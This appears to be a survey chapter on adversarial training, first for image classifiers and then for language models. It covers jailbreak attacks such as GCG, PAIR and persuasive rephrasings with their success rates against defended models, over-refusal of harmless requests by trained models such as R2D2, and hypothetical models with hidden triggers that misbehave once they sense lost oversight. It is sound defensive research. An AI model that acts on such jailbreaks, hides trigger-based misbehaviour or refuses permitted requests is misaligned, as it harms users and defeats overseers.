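The form of the data matters as much as the number of dimensions. In a second problem, every entry of the input is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class only slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need up to about √d examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to +1 or −1 needs no more examples than it does without an adversary, because rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues take this as a reason why robustness is much easier to get on MNIST, where the digits are nearly black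 and white. On SVHN, which consists of colour photographs, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy as they added training images.

On CIFAR-10, they found that a wide residual network fitted the whole training set even under attack but classified only 47% of the attacked test images correctly. The capacity experiment of Mądry and colleagues had shown a similar gap between training and test images.

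### Robust overfitting

Training for longer can widen the gap. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured accuracy under 10-step PGD throughout training. Accuracy on the test images rose sharply when the learning rate dropped after 100 epochs, and peaked at 56.8% shortly afterwards. After that, the loss on perturbed training images kept falling, but accuracy on perturbed test images fell to 48.6%. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. It is a gradual decline on new images, unlike catastrophic overfitting, which destroys robustness on the training images too.

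They found the same pattern on four data sets and under two norms. The table gives test accuracy under PGD, converted from their error rates.

| Data set | Norm | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
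| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robustness on them during training, and kept the version of the network that did best. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% test accuracy under PGD, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on the test set itself.

This result also showed that much of the apparent algorithmic progress in newer methods had come from when people stopped training. TRADES, which balances the loss on clean images against the loss on perturbed ones, had reported 56.6% accuracy and seemed a clear advance on PGD training. With the same test and architecture, PGD training reached 57.7% when stopped at its best point. TRADES fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues let it run to the end.

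Other standard remedies did no better than stopping early. At the end of training, the ResNet-18's accuracy was 44.8% with a penalty on the squared weights and 47.0% with an ℓ1 penalty. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%. Wider networks were more robust at both their best and final points in training, but they still lost robustness between the two. Only extra data clearly helped. Accuracy reached 59.8% with early stopping and 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

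Solving the min-max problem on the training images doesn't guarantee robustness on new ones. Training minimises the average worst-case loss over the training images, while robust risk is the average over the whole data distribution. The ball around a training photograph contains only near-copies of that photograph, so a low loss throughout it places no direct limit on the loss at a different photograph. Training can keep lowering the average on the training images after robust risk has begun to rise.

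Memorisation alone doesn't explain the decline, though it makes it less surprising. If adversarial training is seen as learning from a list, a large network can memorise that list. Perturbing each of 50,000 photographs in 200 ways gives ten million entries but still only 50,000 different photographs. However, ordinary training also memorises its data, and Rice and colleagues note that its test performance usually keeps improving. The Gaussian example suggests that the perturbed task is different because small errors in the weights, harmless on clean images, add up under attack. Cevher and his co-workers blame the attacker's loss function instead. The benefit from extra images suggests that a shortage of data is at least part of the cause, but the loss may also contribute.

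### More data, larger networks and the current record

Progress on CIFAR-10 since then has come largely from adding data. On the RobustBench leaderboard, a 2019 network trained with extra unlabelled images has a robust accuracy of 59.53% against perturbations of up to 8/255. Later work replaced collected images with generated ones, and by 2023 the best networks had reached about 71%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this can go. They trained wide residual networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and varied the quality of the images too. They then fitted formulas such as

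loss = E + A/P^a + B/M^b,

where P is the number of parameters, M is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. B and E also depend on image quality, so that poor images raise the floor as well as slow the progress towards it.

According to the fitted formulas, network size and data should increase at about the same rate when the generated images are good. Earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters reached a robust accuracy of 71.59% with the same amount of training computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. The best network was trained on 500 million samples, drawn from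 real images and 300 million generated ones, and had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

In April 2026 RobustBench still ranked the network first. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same network. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under stronger attacks designed to get past that operation. Both entries date from 2024, so the best listed robust accuracy did not improve in 2025 or early 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks in this category of the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024. The standstill may therefore reflect a lack of new entries as much as a lack of progress.

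Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best network needed. This estimate deserves caution because it extrapolates over nine powers of ten, and particularly because it assumes that methods stay the same.

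Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the ceiling to perturbed images that no longer match their labels. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the perturbed versions, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because too few of the four gave the original label. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

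Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole perturbed test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but the human labels came from three people who belonged to the team. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure human robust accuracy, because the attack was designed to find images that fool the network. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%, so they account for only part of its errors.

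The finding matters for both views because each assumes that every perturbation in S preserves the label. Where this fails, a longer list of perturbations contains more wrongly labelled examples, and a better search for the worst perturbation finds them more reliably. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is therefore too large for some images, and it also leaves out many changes that people hardly notice.

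### Perturbation types that conflict

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows that enlarging the set of perturbations to include kinds it left out can require a trade-off. The paper uses the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones.

In the earlier example, with 10,000 weak features of mean 0.04y, an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.08 can reverse all the weak features but barely change the strong one. An ℓ1 adversary's budget instead limits the sum of the absolute changes. With a budget of 2, it can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, whereas reversing all the weak features would take a budget of 10,000 × 0.08 = 800. The strong feature is therefore robust under the ℓ∞ norm but not under the ℓ1 norm.

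No classifier can resist both adversaries. The proof is short:

1. Take an input with label +1 and let the ℓ∞ adversary reverse its weak features. The strong feature now points to +1 and the weak ones to −1.
2. Take an input with label −1 and let the ℓ1 adversary reverse its strong feature. Again the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1.
3. The two kinds of input have exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with all the signs exchanged.
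4. The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%.

Always answering +1 gives 50% accuracy under each attack, and no classifier has a better average. Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for ℓ∞ perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts. If the strong feature is one pixel in a grid, a shift can hide it among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores every pixel where the strong feature might land is safe from shifts but can use only the weak features.

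These data have no robust solution, unlike the two-feature example from the earlier sections, which had one that a bad training method could miss. Neither a complete list of perturbations nor a perfect search for the worst one would therefore help. Real images may not be as unfavourable as these data, and Tramèr and Boneh tested them separately.

### Training on every type or only on the worst

Their experiment is the closest to a direct test of the two views. For every training image, the program runs one attack for each perturbation type. The average strategy trains on all the resulting images with equal weight, as one would with a list. The maximum strategy trains only on the image with the highest loss, as the min-max formula requires.

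On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh combined ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, with budgets of 0.3, 10 and 2 respectively. Separately, they combined ℓ∞ perturbations with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. On CIFAR-10 they paired an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 with either an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8) or the same rotations and shifts. They devised a new ℓ1 attack for training because the ordinary gradient step for that norm changes only one pixel value at a time.

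The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each network classified correctly under every attack of every type. "Best single type" is the best result from training on only one type. The ceiling is the share a network could reach if resisting one type did not reduce its accuracy on the others.

| Data and types | Best single type | Average | Maximum | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ℓ∞, ℓ1, ℓ2 | 6.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
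| MNIST: ℓ∞, rotations and shifts | 0.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞, ℓ1 | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞, rotations and shifts | 8.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% |

Both strategies beat single-type training every time, often by a wide margin, and both fall short of the ceiling. The maximum strategy beats the average strategy in all four cases, as the min-max view predicts, but only by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy of 61% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The consistent direction is some evidence of a real advantage, but the experiment can't establish a difference of this size.

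The maximum strategy had the higher mean accuracy over the perturbation types in three of the four cases, by 0.3 to 1.6 points, although the average strategy should win on this measure if each strategy does best at its own objective. The average strategy was ahead only for CIFAR-10 with rotations and shifts, by 73.0% to 72.4%.

The results are similar partly because most images are either safe from all types or safe from none, as Tramèr and Boneh observe. For the maximum strategy on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the figures imply that only 6% of test images resist exactly one of the two types. For the rest, the average and the worst case are the same. Cross-entropy probably narrows the difference further. The size of its gradient with respect to the correct class's score is one minus the probability of that class, so a perturbed image that gets a probability of 0.1 counts nine times as much as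 one that gets 0.9. An equal average of losses therefore already gives more weight to the worst type.

The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate enumeration from min-max optimisation. Both strategies use a gradient search within each norm ball, so the average strategy uses a list of two or three worst cases, not arbitrary perturbations. The comparison tests how to combine perturbation types after the search has found a worst case for each.

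The CIFAR-10 networks trained on two types of perturbation reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so a large network could fit both types there. The shortfall in accuracy appeared on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they failed to find features that resist both types. If so, the shortfall comes partly from having too little data, as in the Gaussian example, and the large generated data sets of later years might reduce it.

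*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* cautions that the accuracies could fall under attacks with random restarts, which it says Tramèr and Boneh do not mention. But their published paper reports that the gradient attacks used 40 restarts per image on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

### When the search fails for some of the types

The MNIST result for three norms is also poor because a network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of the dataset learns first-layer filters that return zero for any pixel value below 0.3. Background pixels are 0, so no ℓ∞ perturbation within the budget can switch these filters on. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 adversary can switch them on by changing a few pixels a lot, but the gradient at a background pixel doesn't reveal this because the filters are off.

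The ℓ∞-trained network therefore looked robust to ℓ2 perturbations but wasn't. Its accuracy was 78.1% under ℓ2 PGD but 14.0% under an attack that uses only the network's decisions. A network trained on ℓ2 perturbations scored lower under PGD, the measure that training uses, at 74.7%, but was still 71.8% accurate under all the ℓ2 attacks combined.

Both multi-type strategies learned the same filters. Taking the maximum over types doesn't help when the search has underestimated the loss from one of them, because the program then picks the wrong type as the worst. As with one-step training, the min-max formula describes the right objective, but the network learned to make the search fail.

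### Learned weights and mixed perturbations

Training need not choose between equal weights and a single worst type. Wang and colleagues' unified min-max framework learns weights over the perturbation types. The idea follows from the fact that the largest of several losses equals the highest weighted average of them. Writing L₁ to Lₙ for the losses on the types,

max(L₁, …, Lₙ) = max over w of (w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ),

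where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. Without any restriction, all the weight goes to the worst type. Subtracting a penalty such as (γ/2)·Σ(wᵢ − 1/n)² keeps the weights closer together. With two types, losses of 1.0 and 0.6, and γ = 1, the best weights are 0.7 and 0.3. A very large γ gives the average strategy, and any γ below 0.4 gives the maximum strategy in this example. The two strategies are thus the ends of one scale, in the same way that Feige and colleagues' algorithm turned a finite list into a game by reweighting it.

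Even a perfect solution for several perturbation types doesn't cover mixtures of them. An attacker might use part of its budget on a small rotation and the rest on ℓ∞ noise. For a linear classifier, mixing two norms gives the attacker no advantage. If the first type can lower the score by at most a and the second by at most b, a share β of the first and 1 − β of the second lowers it by at most βa + (1 − β)b, which is never more than the larger of a and b. This argument doesn't apply to rotations, which aren't additive noise, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing them with ℓ∞ noise can be stronger than either alone.

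Their networks, which had trained on each kind of perturbation but not on mixtures of them, behaved accordingly. On CIFAR-10, mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 perturbations lowered the accuracy of the maximum strategy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ perturbations with rotations and shifts lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

### Attacks that nobody trained on

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a test of defences against perturbations their designers did not anticipate. It includes four new attacks. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks and that the usual ℓ∞ tests measured only a narrow part of a network's robustness.

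More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is weak. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Its list of networks gives the same reference for two different papers, so the figure needs an independent check.

Training on one type of perturbation can also protect against another. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments, training on ℓ1 perturbations gave 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every value by 4/255 has an ℓ1 size of about 48, six times the budget used in training, so most of these attacks lay far outside the set of perturbations used in training. But ℓ∞ training gave only 16.4% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks and 8.9% under rotations and shifts, where an ordinary network had 5.9%.

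We can't predict these numbers from either view, because both cover only perturbations in S. The features that a network learns are a better guide. Training against one type of perturbation can protect against another if both disrupt the same fragile patterns, but not if the second disrupts the patterns that the trained network relies on.

### Patching known attacks, or solving the wrong problem

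Critics conclude that adversarial training only patches known attacks. They often cite the failure of MNIST networks outside the ℓ∞ ball, which some authors have called overfitting. Tramèr and Boneh consider that label somewhat unfair, because the network does resist ℓ∞ perturbations, as it was trained to. On this view, the fault lies in the chosen set of perturbations rather than in the method.

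The reply is right about what the min-max objective covers. A rotation that fools an ℓ∞-trained network doesn't contradict a low robust risk for the ℓ∞ ball, whereas a successful new search of the same ball would. But the reply is less helpful for defending a real system, because real attackers don't keep to a norm ball and it isn't always possible to choose a better set. Robustness to one type of perturbation can conflict with robustness to another, the union of two types omits perturbations that mix them, and a set large enough to be safe may contain images that no longer fit their labels.

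Adding the missing perturbations and training again would help to separate the two explanations. If the problem was the set of perturbations, the network should become robust to the new type while losing little robustness to the old one, even under searches that training didn't use. An experiment on CIFAR-10 with rotations and shifts comes close to this. Adding them to ℓ∞ training with the maximum strategy raised accuracy under rotations and shifts from 8.9% to 75.2%, and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy only from 71.0% to 69.6%. The test attack went through all the small rotations and shifts, while training had tried only ten random ones per image, so the network had learned more than the particular perturbations tried in training.

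The three-norm MNIST result counts against the method, at least when it uses gradient searches. Training included ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, but the network still failed under new searches of the same sets, so a better choice of set would not have fixed the problem.

A further experiment could test whether adversarial training protects networks against more than the types of perturbation used in training. Researchers would train networks on one, two, four and eight types, with the same images, network size and amount of computation, and always test them on types held back from training. Accuracy on the held-back types should rise with the number of training types if adversarial training teaches more generally robust features, and stay flat if it protects only against the types used in training. The held-back types would need to be unlike the training types, because otherwise accuracy might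 rise only because some training perturbations were close to the test ones.

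## Adversarial training of language models

A large language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts, known as jailbreaks, get a harmful answer anyway. In adversarial training, developers search for such prompts and train the model to refuse them. The loop is the same as for images, but defining what the adversary may do and searching for the worst case are much harder with text.

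### Perturbation sets for text

An image and its perturbed copy differ by a small vector. With text, adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while two prompts with no words in common can mean the same thing. Therefore, no norm identifies the set of prompts that should get the same answer.

*MixAT* (2025), a paper on combining several kinds of adversarial training, describes two common substitutes for the norm ball. One is the set of all prompts formed by adding k tokens to the end of the original, which has about 10^90 members when k = 20 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The other is the set of all prompts that make the same request in other words. The suffix set is precisely defined but leaves out most of what attackers do. The set of rephrasings is closer to what a defender needs, but nobody can say exactly what belongs to it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler,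 Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that real attackers are not confined to either set, since their only limit is that they must submit text.

Both views of adversarial training are harder to apply to language models. A list of attack prompts covers an unknown share of the possible attacks, and the covering argument doesn't apply because it needs a distance between perturbations. The min-max problem takes a maximum over a set that nobody can write down, so robust risk has a definite value only for a substitute such as the suffix set. The loss is also less clear than for a classifier, whose answer is either right or wrong, because people disagree about which answers are harmful. Researchers usually have another language model decide.

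The search is also harder. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that gradient methods can't produce text attacks directly, because the step that turns text into tokens is not differentiable. A language model represents each token by a vector called its embedding. A small step along the gradient usually moves the embedding to a point that belongs to no token, so finding a text attack requires trying many candidate prompts.

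### Training on collected prompts

In the simplest defence, which follows the enumeration view, developers collect attack prompts, pair each with a refusal, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test of attacks and defences, mentions an earlier experiment of this kind by Jain and colleagues, who trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts and got negative results.

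A later experiment in *MixAT* shows more clearly that a model trained on such a list can learn a rule that covers other rewritten requests, but not attacks of a different kind. Its PAP-AT baseline trains a model on harmful requests rephrased according to 40 predefined persuasion strategies, without any search for the model's weaknesses. Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 87.5% of the rephrased test requests before this training and 2.5% afterwards. Two automated attacks that also rewrite the request, TAP and PAIR, succeeded on only 5% and 15%, although training had not included them. But jailbreaks written by people still succeeded on 57.5%, and GCG, an automated search for a suffix, on 55%.

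### Refreshing the list

Mazeika and colleagues' own method, R2D2, updates the attack prompts during training. It keeps a pool of 180 prompts and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and improve each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
2. Update the parameters to make the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. At the same time, train on ordinary conversations so that the model remains useful.
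3. Every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

Training with the pool took 128 GPU hours. A full GCG search takes 20 minutes per prompt on one GPU, so running a new search for each of the 4,000 prompts used in 500 updates would have taken about 1,300 GPU hours.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the R2D2 version of Zephyr, compared with about 30% against Llama 2 Chat, previously the most robust model. The test used new requests and new searches, so the model had learned more than the prompts in its pool, as the min-max view predicts for the suffix set. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need several different attacks. When *MixAT* tested the same model, GCG failed on every request, but persuasive rephrasings succeeded on 65%.

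R2D2 also made the model refuse harmless requests. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests used in training were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse commands, whatever they asked for. Common benchmarks did not reveal this because they omit the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, and without it the model rarely refuses.

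### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Xhonneux and colleagues made the search cheaper by letting the adversary change the embeddings rather than the words. For a prompt of n tokens, the perturbation δ consists of n vectors, each no longer than ε. Let x be a harmful request, ŷ a harmful answer and y a refusal. The adversary looks for

δ\* = the allowed δ with the highest log p(ŷ | x + δ),

where x + δ stands for the perturbed embeddings and p for the model's probability. Training then minimises

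average of [ log p(ŷ | x + δ\*) − log p(y | x + δ\*) ] − average of log p(v | u),

where u is an ordinary prompt and v a good answer to it. The first term makes the harmful answer less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third stops the model from refusing everything. Without it, constant refusal would be an easy solution, like the single answer that the smallest MNIST networks gave to every image.

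This method is called continuous adversarial training (CAT). The adversary maximises the probability of one harmful answer, while the defender minimises a different loss, so the objective is not quite a min-max problem and Danskin's theorem doesn't apply, even if the adversary finds the exact maximum. The first term of the defender's loss can also fall without limit as the harmful answer's probability approaches zero, so Xhonneux and colleagues largely stop rewarding reductions beyond a cut-off.

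A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It measures how far training has shifted the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer, compared with the original model, and aims for a fixed shift instead of the largest possible one. (The printed objective has a minus sign that would push the shift away from its target.)

The saving comes from the gradient. Ten steps of PGD-style search take 20 passes through the network, while one GCG update takes 2,570. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much computation in total, but they assume 2,000 updates. With the 500 that Mazeika and colleagues describe, the ratio would be about 75.

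### What the ball contains

The budget ε was between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. If two tokens have embeddings of equal length at right angles, the distance between them is 1.4 times that length, far more than the budget. A ball of this size will then contain no prompt except the original. It can't contain a suffix attack either, because a suffix adds tokens and the ball keeps their number fixed. Even a perfect solution to the inner problem therefore guarantees nothing about any other text, whereas in an image the ball at least contains the perturbations the defender is worried about.

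Any protection against real prompts must therefore come from what the model learns inside the ball. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five small open models, and all of them became considerably more robust to text attacks, although PAIR still often succeeded against two of the CAT models. A version of Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack on 40 test requests. Fine-tuning without perturbations did not improve robustness, so the improvement came from the perturbations. One-step perturbations worked about as well as ten-step ones, with a slightly worse trade-off between robustness and usefulness.

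They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks could stand in for GCG. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a sample of four models would give, and all the models were versions of one small model. This is too little evidence to justify replacing text attacks with embedding attacks in testing.

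### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the network, to the activations passed between layers. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compares it to a safety factor in construction. Engineers may design a building to carry five times its maximum load, and by the same reasoning developers should train a model to withstand stronger disturbances than any prompt can cause.

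The comparison is helpful but incomplete. A building that carries five times the load also carries the normal load, but a ball around one prompt's activations may not include the activations that a jailbreak produces. A perturbation might represent a change in what the network has inferred from the prompt, which no small change of wording could cause, or a state that no text produces, and its length doesn't indicate which.

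Casper reports that a targeted version, which steers the model towards a particular harmful answer, outperformed R2D2 while using 35 to 750 times less computation, depending on the measure. The tests in *MixAT* were less favourable. One latent-trained version of Zephyr answered 93.2% of a set of harmless requests, but for 97.5% of the harmful requests, at least one attack succeeded. Another version reduced that attack success rate to 52.5% but answered only 38.4% of the harmless requests. The publicly released latent-trained version of Llama 3 did better, though retraining with the published code did not reproduce its robustness.

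### Combining text and continuous perturbations

*MixAT* starts from a rephrased request and then perturbs its embeddings, so the search covers a ball around each rephrasing as well as around the original. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B. The middle columns show the share of 40 requests for which each attack got a harmful answer. "Any" counts a request if at least one of seven tests, including simply asking, succeeded. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. The harmless requests come from XSTest, which is designed to reveal needless refusals.

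| Training | Rephrasings | GCG | Human-written | Any | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| PAP-AT | 2.5% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

PAP-AT, R2D2 and CAT each protect well against some attacks, but an attacker who can try every attack still succeeds on at least 70% of the requests. MixAT, which combines rephrasings with continuous perturbations, reduces this to 15%, even though its training did not include GCG or human-written jailbreaks. TAP and PAIR failed on every request against MixAT.

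A related method, DualAT, trains on rephrasings and on perturbed originals, but not on perturbed rephrasings. With DualAT, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests to Zephyr and 37.5% of requests to Llama 3, compared with 15% and 25% with MixAT. The test used only 40 requests, so these are differences of three and five requests. In the image experiments of Tramèr and Boneh, training on two types of perturbation similarly left networks less robust to mixtures of them.

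The same work compares a fixed list of perturbations with a refreshed one. When the program computed all the perturbations on the original model before training, the share of requests with at least one successful attack rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3. (The 12.5% comes from the text; the main table gives 15%.) The Zephyr increase amounts to about five requests, but the Llama 3 increase is hard to attribute to chance alone. Perturbations that fooled the original model were evidently a poor guide to the model's weaknesses during training.

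Needless refusals remain the main drawback. The MixAT versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-14B, another open model, answered only about 40% of the XSTest requests, compared with at least 98% before training. These requests are deliberately difficult, but the same two models answered 85% to 90% of 40 simpler ones. For Zephyr, adding GCG prompts to the mix lowered the share of requests with at least one successful attack from 15% to 7.5%, but training took about eight times as long.

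### Giving hard prompts more weight

All these methods search for a worst case around each prompt and then average the losses over the prompts. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace that average with a second worst case. Their method, WARDEN, lets an adversary shift weight towards prompts with high losses, within a limit on how far the weights may move from equality. In the version they use, the best weight for a prompt with loss L is proportional to

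exp(L/τ),

where τ controls the strength of the effect. If three prompts have a loss of 0 and a fourth has a loss of 2, the fourth gets 71% of the weight at τ = 1 and 29% at τ = 10. A large τ gives the ordinary average, while a τ near zero puts all the weight on the worst prompt. The method resembles the reweighting of finite lists by Feige and colleagues, and it leaves the search for perturbations unchanged.

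Adding WARDEN to CAPO lowered the average attack success rate across four kinds of test from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr and from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral-7B. It made less difference where training already worked well. On Llama 3, one version of WARDEN reduced attack success to zero, but the model answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless requests. A version that recalculated τ at every step kept the model about as useful as before and lowered attack success from 6.25% to 4.5%.

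Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of test: direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG, and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks automatically. They didn't include the rewriting attacks that did best against CAT. On Llama 3, the *MixAT* figures for CAT give an average attack success rate of 3.1% across those four tests, but PAIR succeeded on 70% of the requests. An average near zero on these tests therefore doesn't establish that a model resists other attacks.

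### Training attacker and defender together

Reinforcement learning is another way around the missing gradient because it needs only a score for each finished prompt. The attacker can therefore be a language model that earns a reward when its prompt gets a harmful answer. The defender earns a reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If both keep learning, the attacker keeps updating the list of prompts the defender trains on, and the perturbation set consists of the prompts the attacker can write.

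This produces readable prompts of many kinds, but it makes the training depend on which attacks the attacker can find. An attacker that finds one reliable trick tends to repeat it unless the reward also favours variety. The defender may also lose its resistance to old attacks while learning to resist new ones, as in the alternating games described earlier. An early compromise, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to Ge and colleagues (2023), was to generate new attack prompts four times during training.

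Experience with games is a reason for caution about adversarial training. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, became stronger than any human player but still lost to programs trained specifically to exploit it. In training it played a copy of itself, which did not search for the same weaknesses.

### Weak attacks and unreliable comparisons

Schwinn and colleagues warn that research on language models may repeat the history of image defences, many of which seemed robust until someone tested them properly. The danger is greater for language models because automated text attacks are weak. They often fail even against undefended models, and skilled people still do better, so a low success rate may reflect a poor search more than a robust model.

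Researchers could check an attack on an image model by letting it change the image without limit. The attack should then always succeed, so a failure meant that something was wrong with the test. This check doesn't work for language models, because even unrestricted text attacks may fail without considerable manual effort. Exact verification doesn't scale to models this large either.

Two evaluations of the same published models ranked them in opposite orders. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the PAIR attack succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, while *MixAT* reports 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. Both tests used only 40 requests, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a reversal, so some difference in the test procedure probably mattered. Repeated attempts also matter. *MixAT* reports that when ten answers were sampled for each prompt, more random sampling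 hardly changed the average rate of harmful answers but raised the chance that at least one of the ten was harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend narrower tests with clear outcomes. For example, researchers could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives one secret input. They would know that a successful input exists, so they could attribute any failure to find it to the attack. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may miss realistic threats. People, not automated attacks, discovered that rewording a request could get past many models' refusals. Casper describes a similar case in industry, in which the company Gray Swan AI released Cygnet, a model he considered highly robust. Within about a day, testers had found simple prompts that got past its refusals.

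### Inputs that nobody can construct

Some alignment researchers hope to use adversarial training not only to stop misuse but also on models that have learned the wrong goal and would pursue it in situations that training never included. As Casper says, nobody can establish a model's safety by checking every possible input. Developers search for failures instead, and an unknown number remain undiscovered.

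Even a perfect search of the inputs developers can produce can miss an input that makes a model misbehave. Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to have factored. Developers can describe the dangerous input but can't write it down, so they can't train on it. A more realistic example is a model that behaves well until it sees convincing evidence that its developers have lost control of it.

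Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested making the adversary's task easier by having it only describe inputs that would make the model behave unacceptably. Evan Hubinger developed the idea in 2019 as "relaxed adversarial training". The adversary proposes a class of inputs, such as all prompts containing the factors of RSA-2048. An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to meet such an input and how likely it would be to behave unacceptably if it did. Training lowers the product of the two probabilities. This is still a min-max problem, but the adversary maximises over descriptions instead of individual inputs.

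Estimating what the model would do is the hard part, because nobody can run it on an input that doesn't exist. The overseer must infer this from the model's internal structure, which requires much better tools for understanding networks. Latent adversarial training is a rough substitute. Changing the activations might put the network in the state it would enter after reading the factors, even if nobody has found the factors. But the ball may not contain this state, and the search may not reach it even if it does.

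### Can adversarial training help with alignment?

A system may use one network to score plans and another to search for plans that the first scores highly. The first network can be unsafe even if it scores nearly all ordinary plans correctly, because the search will favour plans that it wrongly scores highly, much as PGD finds inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

The image results give some reason for cautious optimism. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations that fool an adversarially trained classifier often change what people see too. This suggests that the strange errors of ordinary networks are not an unavoidable result of training by gradient descent, and that better methods and more computation could remove many of them.

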